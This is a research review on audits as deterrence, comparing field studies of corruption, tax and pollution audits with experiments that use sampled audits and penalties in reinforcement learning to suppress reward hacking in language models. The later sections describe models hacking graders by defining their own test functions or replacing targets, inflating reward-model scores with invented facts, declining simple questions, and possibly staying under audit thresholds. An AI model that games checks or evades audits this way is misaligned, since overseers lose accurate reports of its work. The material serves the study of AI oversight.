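A developer can commit to an audit rate more easily than a government can, by writing it into the training program. But a model may learn to exploit a fixed monitor, so Agarwal, Lin and colleagues train the auditor as well in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026). In their setup, a *solver* gives good or bad answers and an *auditor* decides which to examine. The solver gains something extra from a bad answer, for instance because earlier training favoured plausible guesses over admissions of ignorance. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, not that the model reasons about rewards.

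For each side, a margin shows which way training pushes:

solver's margin = audit rate × (reward for a good answer − reward for a caught bad answer) − extra gain from a bad answer

auditor's margin = reward for a catch − cost of an audit − share of good answers × (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

When the solver's margin is positive, training pushes it towards good answers. When the auditor's is positive, training pushes it to audit more. Setting both to zero gives the mixed equilibrium:

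audit rate = extra gain from a bad answer ÷ (reward for a good answer − reward for a caught bad answer)

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a good answer earns 1 point, a caught bad answer earns −1, and the extra gain is 0.4. The audit rate is then 0.4 ÷ 2, or 20 percent. If the auditor earns 1 point for a catch, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses 0.5 for each false alarm, the share of good answers is 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60 percent. Changing the solver's penalty from −1 to −3 cuts the audit rate to 10 percent but leaves the share of good answers at 60 percent. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 4 increases that share to 87 percent.

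Gradual training may not settle at this equilibrium. The developer wants good answers with few audits, but when audits stop, training moves the solver back towards bad answers if they bring any extra gain. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a controller that keeps changing the rewards.

They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The solver either wrote Python code for a problem or abstained. The auditor read the code and either wrote a one-line test meant to expose a bug or let the code pass. In each of 80 rounds, the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, trained the solver and then the auditor with it, and scored the pair on held-out problems. A correct answer that the auditor passed scored 1, a caught error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1. The controller favoured reward sets that had scored well recently but kept trying others.

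The researchers compared the controller with three baselines. One trained only the solver, for the same total number of training steps. The other two trained both models with fixed rewards. Of these, one used a simple correctness score, and the other used the default set from which the researchers built the controller's options. They measured hallucinations, meaning wrong solutions that the solver submitted when it could have abstained, as a share of all samples. The rate before training was 61.9 percent.

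| Training method | Hallucinations after training |
|---|---|
| Controller changes the rewards | 28.6% |
| Both models, default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The controller's rate was 52 percent lower than the best baseline's. Some of the drop could have come from abstaining more, but the solver also got a much larger share of its attempted answers right. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, it hallucinated on 56.75 percent, compared with 84 percent for the model trained with the correctness reward. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and its total score was lower than the untrained model's.

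Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so luck may account for part of the difference. They also did not vary the solver's penalty alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether heavier penalties reduce auditing. Because they ran the benchmark's tests on every solution to assign rewards, the solver could lose points even for errors that the auditor missed. In a sampled audit, nobody would know about those errors, so the penalty for the errors the auditor caught would have to be large enough to make up for the missed ones.

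## What field studies show about audits and behaviour

Becker's condition specifies when an audit should deter someone who weighs the odds, but testing whether audits do deter is difficult for two reasons. Auditors usually go where they expect trouble, so the parties they visit can look worse than the rest even when the audits work. And if the audited party can influence how researchers measure misconduct, it will appear to behave better when it has only become better at hiding misconduct. Researchers have used lotteries, random assignment and accidents of geography to help with the first problem, but fewer have solved the second.

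### How much a higher audit rate deters

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) dealt with both problems. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road, with budgets averaging about $8,900. Government auditors normally visited 4 percent of such projects. Olken picked subdistricts at random, and the 283 study villages in them learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come.

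To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material always disappears during construction, so the team built four short roads to measure the normal loss. Villagers didn't know about the survey until the engineers arrived.

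In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7 percent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 percent where an audit was certain. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, and one way of analysing the data reduces it from 8.5 points to 4.8. When culverts and retaining walls are included, the drop is about 9 points whichever way Olken analysed it. The engineers finished before the final audits, and villages that auditors had also visited during construction did no better than the others. The warning of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

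Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied a much smaller change in the audit rate. In 2011 Medicare began letting private audit firms reclaim payments for unnecessary hospital stays. Each firm has its own region, and some audit far more than others, so Shi compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of regional borders.

In a 2009 experiment, Brazil's federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) summarizes Zamboni and Litschig's results from this experiment. In another experiment, published in 2018, Esther Duflo and colleagues had the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat double its inspections of randomly chosen factories.

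| Audited party | Change in auditing | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian villages | Chance of an audit up from 4% to 100% | Missing spending down from 27.7% to 19.2% |
| Brazilian municipalities | Chance of an audit up about 20 points, to 25% | Share of purchases with waste or corruption down by about a fifth |
| US hospitals | Share of admissions audited up one point, or 46% | Admissions down about 2% |
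| Gujarat factories | Inspections doubled | Compliance up only slightly |

More auditing usually helps, but the size of the effect varies widely, partly because audits don't always lead to punishment. In Indonesia, auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of villages. Most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Guaranteed audits cut missing spending to about 6 percent in villages where the head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

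Of the field results, those from the Gujarat inspections count most against random audits. The regulator punished only extreme polluters, and random inspections found fewer of them than the inspections it chose. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

The cost of care may explain why the hospital result looks too large for Becker's condition. Auditors reviewed about 4 percent of admissions at the programme's peak, and a hospital that lost a case only had to return the payment, with no fine. But it had already paid for the patient's care. Suppose Medicare pays $6,000 for a stay that costs the hospital $5,000. The hospital gains $1,000 if it keeps the payment and loses $5,000 if it doesn't, so admitting such patients loses money on average once the chance of losing the payment exceeds one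 in six. Audit firms that concentrate on a few kinds of short stay could bring the risk for those stays close to that level. The same audits would probably deter upcoding less, because adding a false diagnosis costs the hospital almost nothing.

### After the auditors leave

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent some people in both groups a letter threatening an audit. Both the earlier audits and the letters raised self-reported income, and a letter saying an audit was certain had more effect than one giving a 50% chance. Shi puts the deterrent effect of the audits at 42 cents for every dollar that auditors had added to a return. The experiment covered only the next year's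 returns, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts.

Since 2003, in Brazil's regular audit lottery, the federal audit office has drawn municipalities in public and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to examine how it spent federal money. By early 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. In the 2018 published version of their study, Avis and colleagues compared municipalities on their second or later audit with others drawn in the same lottery for the first time. Those with an earlier audit had about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption. Simple mismanagement, such as badly completed forms, did not differ between the groups.

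It may seem odd that a past audit should matter when the lottery gives every municipality in a state the same odds. Avis and colleagues explain it by assuming that mayors don't know the odds and learn from what they see:

believed chance of an audit = (a + audits seen) ÷ (a + b + municipalities watched)

Here *a* and *b* describe the mayor's starting belief. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 9, the mayor initially puts the chance of an audit at 10 percent. One audit of the mayor's own municipality raises that estimate to 2 ÷ 11, or 18 percent. If the mayor also hears that auditors visited both neighbouring municipalities, the estimate rises to 4 ÷ 13, or 31 percent.

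The effect of audits on neighbouring municipalities fits this account. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 percent in municipalities with an AM radio station and 10.4 percent in those with local television, but had no detectable effect where there was no local media. Among mayors whom auditors visited twice with no election in between, corruption was 12.7 percent lower than in municipalities with no earlier audit, so voters replacing corrupt mayors after a bad report cannot alone explain the reduction.

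Avis and colleagues found no sign that the effect faded over time. This is surprising because audited municipalities were exempt from the next few lotteries, and a mayor who knew this could have relaxed. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, where politicians could predict when the auditors would come, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement had disappeared by later audits.

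Hospital admissions also stayed down in 2014 and 2015, after Medicare had cut the audits back sharply. Shi points to software that checks a patient's record against Medicare's rules while doctors are deciding whether to admit. Hospitals facing more audits were more likely to install it, and their administrative costs jumped in 2011 and then returned to normal. Once a hospital has installed the software and trained its staff, it can keep admitting fewer patients even if nobody there is worried about an audit.

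These lasting changes account for most of what Medicare saved. Shi estimates that each dollar spent on audits saved $24 to $29, mostly from admissions that never happened. Those admissions account for 89 percent of the savings if Medicare gave back about two-thirds of the money it had reclaimed, under a settlement it offered to hospitals that dropped their appeals, and 72 percent if it kept all the money. Hospitals spent between $178 and $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. The amount reclaimed is therefore an incomplete measure of the programme, because it leaves out most of the savings and the hospitals' compliance costs.

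Audits can also make people less honest. Sebastian Beer and colleagues (2020) followed 7,500 self-employed American taxpayers. Those who owed more tax after an audit reported 64 percent more taxable income the next year than they would have otherwise, while those who owed nothing extra reported about 15 percent less. Presumably some of those who owed nothing extra had cheated and learned that the auditor couldn't tell. The mayors' formula also applies to these taxpayers if detections replace audits, because an audit that misses something makes people think they are less likely to be caught.

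The American tax agency did not choose those audits at random, so the comparison is weaker. Arun Advani and colleagues used random audits of more than 53,000 British tax returns and found that only people with errors on their returns changed their behaviour. Those people reported more tax for about five years, and the effect lasted longest for stable kinds of income. Advani and colleagues concluded that the audits worked mainly by giving the tax agency information. Once the agency knows about a pension, for example, the taxpayer can't plausibly leave it off next year's return.

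On this evidence, a clean audit doesn't always backfire. But an auditor who often misses cheating may do harm by clearing many cheats, and readers can't tell from the published audit rate whether this is happening.

### Where the misconduct goes

Indonesian auditors checked road projects' accounts and inspected the roads, but they didn't check whom the projects hired. Olken surveyed households and found that guaranteed audits made relatives of village officials 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since about 30 percent of all households had such work. Officials who could no longer steal as much gravel may have given jobs to their relatives instead. They may also have hired people they trusted to do the work well, but this is less likely because workers with many other social ties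 in the village saw no similar increase.

The hospitals' response is harder to classify. A 2013 rule exempted stays that crossed two midnights from these audits, so stays that began in the emergency department just after midnight were more likely to be audited than those that began just before. Florida hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the after-midnight patients and 0.7 points more likely to place them under observation, which Medicare pays for as outpatient care. The patients mostly still stayed in the hospital, but were classified as outpatients. Shi found no evidence of harm, since they were no more likely to return within 30 days, although the data did not include deaths. Some of the money Medicare saved on admissions must have gone to outpatient bills.

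Companies can offset almost all of a correction to one reported figure by changing another. Paul Carrillo and colleagues (2017) studied companies in Ecuador after the tax agency told them that their reported revenue was lower than other records showed. The companies raised their reported revenue, often to exactly the agency's figure. They also raised their reported costs, which the agency could not check as easily, by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, so tax receipts hardly changed.

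Brazil is the exception. Avis and colleagues checked whether earlier audits had pushed mayors from one kind of corruption to another, or moved spending into sectors where theft is harder to detect, and found neither. Mayors can't easily predict which programmes the auditors will examine, which makes displacement harder. But the count of corrupt acts comes from the audits themselves, so a mayor who had learned to forge better receipts would look cleaner. Avis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Olken's engineers would have found the missing gravel however good the receipts were, so the Indonesian result is better evidence that misconduct fell, even though the Brazilian study covers more places and more years.

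Displacement can also occur over time, as when air pollution rose on unmonitored days. In each case, someone found the displacement only by collecting data that the auditors had not collected.

### Better evidence or heavier penalties

In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report most income directly to the tax agency, and people report the rest themselves. Kleven and colleagues found that taxpayers failed to declare about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and about 42 percent of the income that no one else reported, although the same law and penalties applied to both. Audits and threatening letters had no effect on how much third-party-reported income people declared, because there was almost no evasion to deter.

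This doesn't prove that third-party reports make people honest, since a plumber's cash differs from a salary in other ways. But the penalties were the same for both, so they can't explain a gap that wide. As the companies in Ecuador show, third-party reports prevent lies only about the figures they contain.

Outside evidence is also unreliable if the outsider depends on the audited party. Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors recorded 7 percent of plants as over the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent were over it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

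Researchers tested new audit rules in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly selected half of the plants, they assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

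The legal penalties for pollution didn't change during the experiment, so honest reports alone were enough to change what the plants did. But the regulator was most likely to punish the dirtiest plants, which suggests that the reports worked because they made an existing threat of punishment credible. The design's main weakness is that Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

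Brazil offers some evidence that tougher consequences reduce corruption. In the 2016 version of their study, Avis and colleagues used their model of mayors' behaviour to simulate different policies. Raising the expected penalties for corruption other than losing votes, such as prosecution, by 5 percent reduced corruption by about 20 percent. Raising the chance that voters discover corruption by 5 percentage points reduced it by 9 percent among first-term mayors and 1 percent among second-term mayors, who could not run again. These results are simulated, and the model's expected legal penalty combines the size of the punishment with the chance of receiving it, so better evidence for prosecutors would raise it too.

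None of these researchers randomly varied the size of a penalty, so the comparison between evidence and penalties is indirect. The studies in Denmark and Gujarat show that better evidence can change conduct while penalties stay the same. The study of Indonesian villages shows that a good deal of theft continues even when an audit is certain, if the evidence rarely leads to punishment. A larger fine would have made little difference there unless the auditors could also have proved who took the money.

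### What carries over to a trained model

Much of the deterrence in these studies depends on things that a language model may lack. A Brazilian mayor remembers an audit and hears about others on the radio, whereas a model normally starts each task with no record of earlier ones unless a developer supplies it. The model has no payments to return or election to lose, and there is no good reason to assume it fears punishment. Developers can therefore infer very little from the size of these effects about how often they need to audit a model. Behaviour in Olken's villages changed after an announcement alone. A model might also behave differently if its instructions mention an audit, but a developer would have to test that directly.

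The hospitals' software is a closer parallel because it changed how hospitals made decisions and kept working after the audits declined. Training can similarly change a model's behaviour without leaving any memory of the audit. But later training on a different reward could undo the change, so a developer can't assume it will last.

The lessons about evidence depend much less on human psychology. A log that the model cannot edit serves the same purpose as a Danish employer's report. Like the records in Ecuador, however, it still allows gaming in whatever it does not cover, such as the choice of tests.

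Developers who use another AI system as the strong check also need to audit that system. If the team that built a model can choose among several reviewers and picks the one that passes the most work, it has recreated Gujarat's market for auditors. Someone outside the team could choose the reviewer and have a second reviewer or a person repeat a random share of the reviews. A few repeats would expose errors as bad as those in Gujarat. If a reviewer reports violations in 7 percent of outputs and the true rate is 59 percent, accurately repeating 20 randomly chosen reviews will turn up about 12 violations, where the reviewer's figure implies one or two.

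Displacement can also happen without fear or planning. If audits penalize edits to test files, training may instead reinforce code that recognizes the test cases and returns memorized answers. To detect this, the developer needs measurements that never affect the reward, just as Olken's engineering survey never affected the official audits. Some of these measurements should cover conduct that the audit ignores, because Olken could not have found the extra jobs for officials' relatives by measuring the roads alone.

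## What audits do when they are built into training

A Brazilian mayor who hears about audits on the radio can stop stealing before an auditor arrives, but a language model in training usually gets no warning. A penalty then reduces hacking only if it changes which answers the training algorithm reinforces.

### Comparing each answer with its siblings

Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimization* or something close to it. The algorithm compares answers within a group, such as the sixteen answers to one programming problem in the earlier example. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward.

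In that example, a pass earned 3.5 points and a well-formed failure 0.5. Suppose that one answer passes by hacking and the other fifteen fail. What an audit achieves depends on the reward it gives the hack:

| Reward for the hack | Hack's advantage | Each failure's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +2.81 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 (caught, treated as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (caught, penalized) | −2.81 | +0.19 |

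Treating the hack as an ordinary failure leaves all sixteen rewards equal, so the algorithm learns nothing from the group. To push the model away from the hack, the reward has to fall below that of an honest failure. Li and colleagues use a *reflected penalty*, which puts a caught hack as far below a failure as a pass is above one:

reflected penalty = 2 × (reward for a failure) − (reward for a pass) = 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5

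The advantage of an uncaught hack also depends on how many other answers to the same problem pass. It is 2.81 if the hack is the only pass, but 0.75 if it is one of twelve passes. The algorithm therefore reinforces an uncaught hack most strongly on problems where few other answers pass.

Many versions of the method also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This *normalization* puts all groups on a similar scale, but it limits the effect of a heavy penalty.

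### Extrapolating a penalty to one answer

An auditor who checks only some of the passing answers can scale up the penalty to make up for the rest. If a pass earns *a*, a full audit would give each hack *c*, and the audit rate is *p*, then the inverse-probability correction gives a caught hack:

a + (c − a) ÷ p

In the version of Countdown-Code that Li and colleagues used, a pass earns 1.2 points and the reflected penalty is −0.8, a difference of 2.0. At an audit rate of 28 percent, a caught hack receives 1.2 − 2.0 ÷ 0.28, or −5.94. The average reward for a hack is then 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, the same as under a full audit. This is an extrapolated penalty like Medicare's, except that all of it falls on the answer the audit caught, while uncaught hacks in the same group keep their full reward.

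Without normalization, this works on average. Li and colleagues proved that the expected update is the same as it would be if the auditor had checked every passing answer. With normalization it isn't, because the large penalty also increases the standard deviation by which the algorithm divides it. In a group of *K* answers, no normalized advantage can fall below:

−(K − 1) ÷ √K

For a group of eight, that limit is −2.47. Li and colleagues give an example with four hacks and four failures, in which the audit catches one hack and gives it a reward of −5.94. After normalization, the caught hack has an advantage of −2.42, each failure has +0.17, and each uncaught hack has +0.59, so the algorithm discourages the caught hack but reinforces the other three.

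At an audit rate of 28 percent, the auditor also misses all four hacks about 27 percent of the time. Averaged over every possible draw, the total push on the hacks is close to zero, whereas a full audit would push strongly against them. Raising the penalty past the cap adds almost nothing, much as it would once a provider is bankrupt. In one training run with this correction and normalization, hacks still made up 19 percent of answers in the last ten steps, compared with less than 1 percent in a run without normalization.

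### Frequent light fines against rare heavy ones

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Becker's prediction that only the product of the audit rate and the penalty matters. The tasks were open-ended requests, where no program can decide whether an answer passes. The weak check was a small *reward model*, which is trained to score answers, and the strong check was the average score from two larger ones.

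They borrowed the term *rent* from economics for the part of a score that quality doesn't justify:

rent = weak score − strong score

Both scores are in standard deviations, measured on answers from before reinforcement learning. The *capture index* is the share of the improvement in the weak score that the strong score doesn't confirm:

capture index = 1 − (gain in strong score ÷ gain in weak score)

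If training raises the weak score by 2.0 and the strong score by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index above 1 means quality fell. Without audits, the index reached 0.41 to 0.66 in four pairings of a model with a reward model. The strong score stopped rising but didn't collapse. In one run, the index was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600, so nearly all the later gains were rent.

The behaviour the models learned depended on what their reward model scored too highly. Neither of the two reward models in these runs could check facts. One gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent laws, towns and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests. The other gave high scores to the appearance of diligence. Models trained on it left 67 or 98 percent of simple factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, and usually explained how to look the answer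 up. Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion scored about as low as not agreeing, and did not become more common.

To add audits, Wang and colleagues gave each answer a chance *p* of a strong check. An unaudited answer kept its weak score. An audited one received:

reward = strong score − F × (rent above the tolerance)

*F* is the fine rate, and the tolerance is a level of rent that 90 percent of answers stayed under before reinforcement learning. If an answer has a strong score of 0.5 and its rent is 1.0 above the tolerance, a fine rate of 5 lowers its score to −4.5, and a rate of 50 lowers it to −49.5.

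The experiment compared audit rates (p) of 2, 5 and 20 percent, with fine rates (F) of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so that p × F was always 1. The audits put the strong score into the reward, so that score was no longer a neutral measure of quality. Two separate AI judges therefore compared each final model's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's.

| Training condition | Share of answers audited | Win rate against the starting model | Capture index |
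|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random, fine rate 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random, fine rate 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random, fine rate 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted, fine rate 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Strong score for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent light fines did better than rare heavy ones. The win rate rose by about 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare heavy fines halved the capture index, but judges rated the answers as barely better.

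Noise may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues did not normalize advantages, so a rare fine could keep its full size. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at the 2 percent audit rate and −7.5 at 20 percent, so a few heavily fined answers could dominate an update. This problem does not arise in Becker's theory, where a fine that is correct on average deters a risk-neutral offender however rarely it is imposed.

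The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of more frequent fines, because a higher audit rate also puts more strong scores into training. The run without fines suggests that the strong scores contribute only 1.4 points at a 5 percent rate, but there was no such run at 20 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came between 2 and 5 percent, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far it is worth raising the rate.

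In the targeted condition, the auditor checked an answer whenever the reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did. At the 5 percent rate, targeted audits beat random ones by 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −1.0 to 5.3. The targeted condition also used more audits than the random one, because Wang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5 percent of answers, but the two reward models disagreed more as training went on and the share rose to 8.2 percent.

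Per thousand audits, random audits at the 5 percent rate improved the win rate by 0.28 points and targeted ones by 0.26. The claim that random audits were as efficient as targeted ones is based on this comparison. Random audits were less efficient at the other rates, where the same calculation gives about 0.10 points per thousand audits at 2 percent and 0.08 at 20 percent.

Wang and colleagues also used the bunching estimator to check for an excess of answers just under the threshold for a targeted audit. They found 3.7 percent more than a smooth curve predicted, with an interval of 0.1 to 7.5 percent. Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1 percent. The interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the model learned to stay under the threshold. Any avoidance was small, since the share of audited answers went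 up.

All the trained models had only one to two billion parameters, and the audit experiments used one model paired with one reward model, with two or three runs per condition.

### Auditing where hacks gain most

Li and colleagues worked with hacks that a program can identify. In their LeetCode setting, which uses programming problems from a practice site, the model can define its own test function, which the grader runs instead of the real tests. In Countdown-Code, the model usually hacks by replacing the target with a number it can reach. They started with models already hacking in about a quarter of their answers and trained them for another 40 steps. The auditor could check a third of the passing answers in LeetCode and 28 percent in Countdown-Code.

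Their main design audits whole groups of answers, starting with the groups where the fewest answers passed, until the budget runs out. Checks do the most good in those groups because an uncaught hack gains the most there. They compared this design with random audits that had the same reflected penalty and budget rule.

| LeetCode audits | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% |
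| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

Targeting removed hacking within about ten steps in all three runs and used roughly half as many strong checks as either random design. The budget was a share of the passing answers, so it shrank as hacks disappeared and fewer answers passed. At the start, 55 to 63 percent of targeted checks found a hack, compared with 44 to 46 percent for random groups.

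Counting only successful hacks understated the difference in behaviour. The strong check counts an answer as correct if it solves the problem, even if it also includes its own test function. Under random group audits, 84 to 95 percent of the late answers defined their own tests. On the easiest third of the held-out problems, 99 percent of answers defined their own tests but only 2 percent were hacks, because the model could usually solve those problems. An auditor who counted only successful hacks there would have missed a habit that caused far more hacks on hard problems.

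### How large the penalty has to be

In these experiments, the reward for a caught hack mattered mostly because of how it ranked against other rewards. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and treated caught hacks as ordinary failures, 46 percent of late answers were hacks. With the reflected penalty, the figure was 0.04 percent. When the auditor checked every passing answer but treated hacks as failures, hacks still made up 1 to 21 percent of answers across three runs.

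Once a caught hack earns less reward than a failure, lowering its reward further may add little. When rewards are normalized within a group and every passing answer in the group is a hack, any penalty that puts the hacks below the failures reverses the push toward hacking almost completely. In the one LeetCode run that used a mild penalty, −0.25 worked as well as −2.5.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar dividing line using a detector that scored every answer from 0 to 1. A pass earned 1 point and a failure earned 0, and the algorithm then subtracted the detector's score multiplied by a chosen weight. With a weight of 0.5, a fully detected shortcut still earned 0.5 points, more than an honest failure. At that weight, 81 percent of passing answers involved cheating, about the same as without a penalty. The rate was 1 to 5 percent with a weight of 10. The prompts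 explicitly allowed shortcuts, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat without encouragement.

Heavier penalties couldn't make up for too few audits. When Li and colleagues cut the LeetCode audit budget to 10 percent of passing answers, their targeted design failed, leaving hack rates of 40 and 45 percent in two runs. A budget of 20 percent was enough. At 10 percent, a penalty of −11.5 suppressed hacking for about 15 steps. The hacking then returned, and when they continued the run, it reached 45 percent within ten steps.

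Scaling up the correction after normalization did work at 10 percent. Li and colleagues calculated how much an audit had changed each answer's normalized advantage and multiplied that change by 3.1. Hacks fell to 0.04 percent in one run, with about a third of the strong checks used at 33 percent. Extrapolation can therefore work with a small sample, provided the algorithm doesn't normalize the larger penalty away.

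A developer can test an audit design before paying for a full training run. Li and colleagues took each starting model's answers to about 1,000 prompts, applied the design and added up the advantages of the hacks. A negative total predicts that training will suppress hacking. The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had recorded in advance. But the size of the total was a poor guide to which design would do best.

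### What unbiased corrections cost

An unbiased correction gives the same update on average as checking everything. Li and colleagues tested two such corrections in Countdown-Code. One was the inverse-probability penalty without normalization. The other, which Nazmus Sakib and colleagues proposed, audits random groups and divides the change in their normalized advantages by the audit rate *q*. Both reduced hacks to about 2 percent or less.

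But the models also solved fewer new problems. Their accuracy was 6 to 12 percentage points lower with the first correction than with targeted audits, and 8 to 11.5 points lower with the second. In one run, they solved about 52 percent of the problems with targeted audits and about 41 percent with the inverse-probability penalty. Some of the gap came from answers that ran past the length limit, but a gap remained in most comparisons when Li and colleagues left out answers without a readable solution.

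The full audit that both corrections imitate stayed within about two points of the targeted design. So the loss came from the randomness of the estimate, not from the update it was estimating. For the group correction, the variance that sampling adds to an answer's advantage is:

variance = (1 − q) ÷ q × (change a full audit would make)²

The multiplier (1 − q) ÷ q is about 2.6 when the audit rate q is 28 percent and 9 when it is 10 percent. One run used the same correction but audited groups with few passes more often, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The targeted design with a fixed penalty is biased, because it leaves many hacks in the other groups uncorrected, but it is much less noisy. With 28 percent of the checks, it came within about two points of the full audit's accuracy.

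Li and colleagues found no such loss from the group correction in LeetCode. However, accuracy there barely changed even when hacking was widespread, so that setting was unlikely to reveal a loss.

### Correcting the update instead of the reward

The *projected audit correction* in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* leaves the rewards alone. After each ordinary update, it adjusts the model a second time:

1. Audit each accepted answer with a fixed probability, and divide each caught hack's weight by that probability.
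2. Use the weighted hacks to estimate which change to the model would make hacks more likely.
3. Remove the part of that change that would affect how often the weak check accepts an answer.
4. Move the model in the opposite direction, usually about as far as the ordinary update moved it.

The third step is meant to protect correct answers. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so if the acceptance rate stays the same and hacks become rarer, correct answers must become more common. The fourth step keeps a rare, heavily weighted catch from producing a very large update.

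The paper tests this on a very small model, with half a billion parameters, that has to turn six digits into twelve using a rule. The weak check covers only the last two of the twelve. Each prompt includes a hint in which those two are correct and at least one of the other ten is wrong, so copying the hint is a hack.

| Training | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
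| No audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| 100% of accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| 50% audited | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| 25% audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

At the 25 percent audit rate, an average run used 72 audits instead of 293. The three audited results are too close to rank, because the spread between runs is two to five points. Without the third step, answers were correct in 96 to 98 percent of cases, so that step mostly helped the model improve sooner.

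The method did not transfer well to Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues report that the original rule ruined a larger model in a single step, so they adapted it to their training setup. Hacks then rose from about a quarter of answers to 65 percent in one run. In another run, without the third step, hacks fell only to 15 percent. Li and colleagues point out that the method still gives hacks their full reward, so every ordinary update keeps reinforcing them.

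### Why random audits worked in some experiments and failed in another

The main results seem to conflict. Random audits were as effective per audit as targeted ones in one experiment, failed completely in another, and nearly eliminated hacks in a third.

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues, LeetCode | *Verifier Errors in RLVR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check | Graded score | Pass or fail | Accept or reject |
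| Hacking at the start | Before training on the weak score | 24% of answers | 39% of answers |
| Random audit rate | 2–20% of answers | 33% of passing answers | 25–100% of accepted answers |
| Penalty scaled up for missed hacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result of random audits | Small improvement in quality | Hacking grew | Hacks fell to about 5% or less |

The penalty explains a good deal. In the LeetCode comparison, Li and colleagues used a penalty of −2.5 without scaling it up for the answers they didn't check. If an auditor checks a third of passing answers at random, a hack earns on average:

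0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) = 1.52

An honest failure earns 0.5, so a model that can't solve a problem still does better by hacking. By this measure, random audits would have needed to cover more than half of the passing answers. The calculation is rough because the algorithm compares answers within groups, but it matches what happened. Targeted audits could succeed with the same penalty because they concentrated on the groups where hacks gained most.

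Random audits suppressed hacking much better with a larger penalty. When Li and colleagues checked single answers at random in Countdown-Code, with the inverse-probability penalty and normalization turned off, hacks fell below 1 percent in all three runs. In LeetCode, they left normalization on and, at an audit rate of 40 percent, used a penalty of −11.5, which is what the inverse-probability formula gives for a target of −2.5. Random checks of single answers suppressed hacking in one run and left hacks at 14 percent in the other, while random checks of whole groups failed to suppress it in both runs. Random selection can therefore work, but it needs a scaled penalty that normalization doesn't weaken.

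The starting hack rate also matters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that hacks pull the model towards more hacking in proportion to their share of accepted answers, if nothing else changes. The LeetCode results are close to all-or-nothing because a design either overcomes this pull or lets hacking spread. Wang and colleagues applied audits from the start of reinforcement learning, before the model had learned to exploit its reward model. But random audits can still work when the starting rate is high, as they did in the digit task with hacks at 39 percent.

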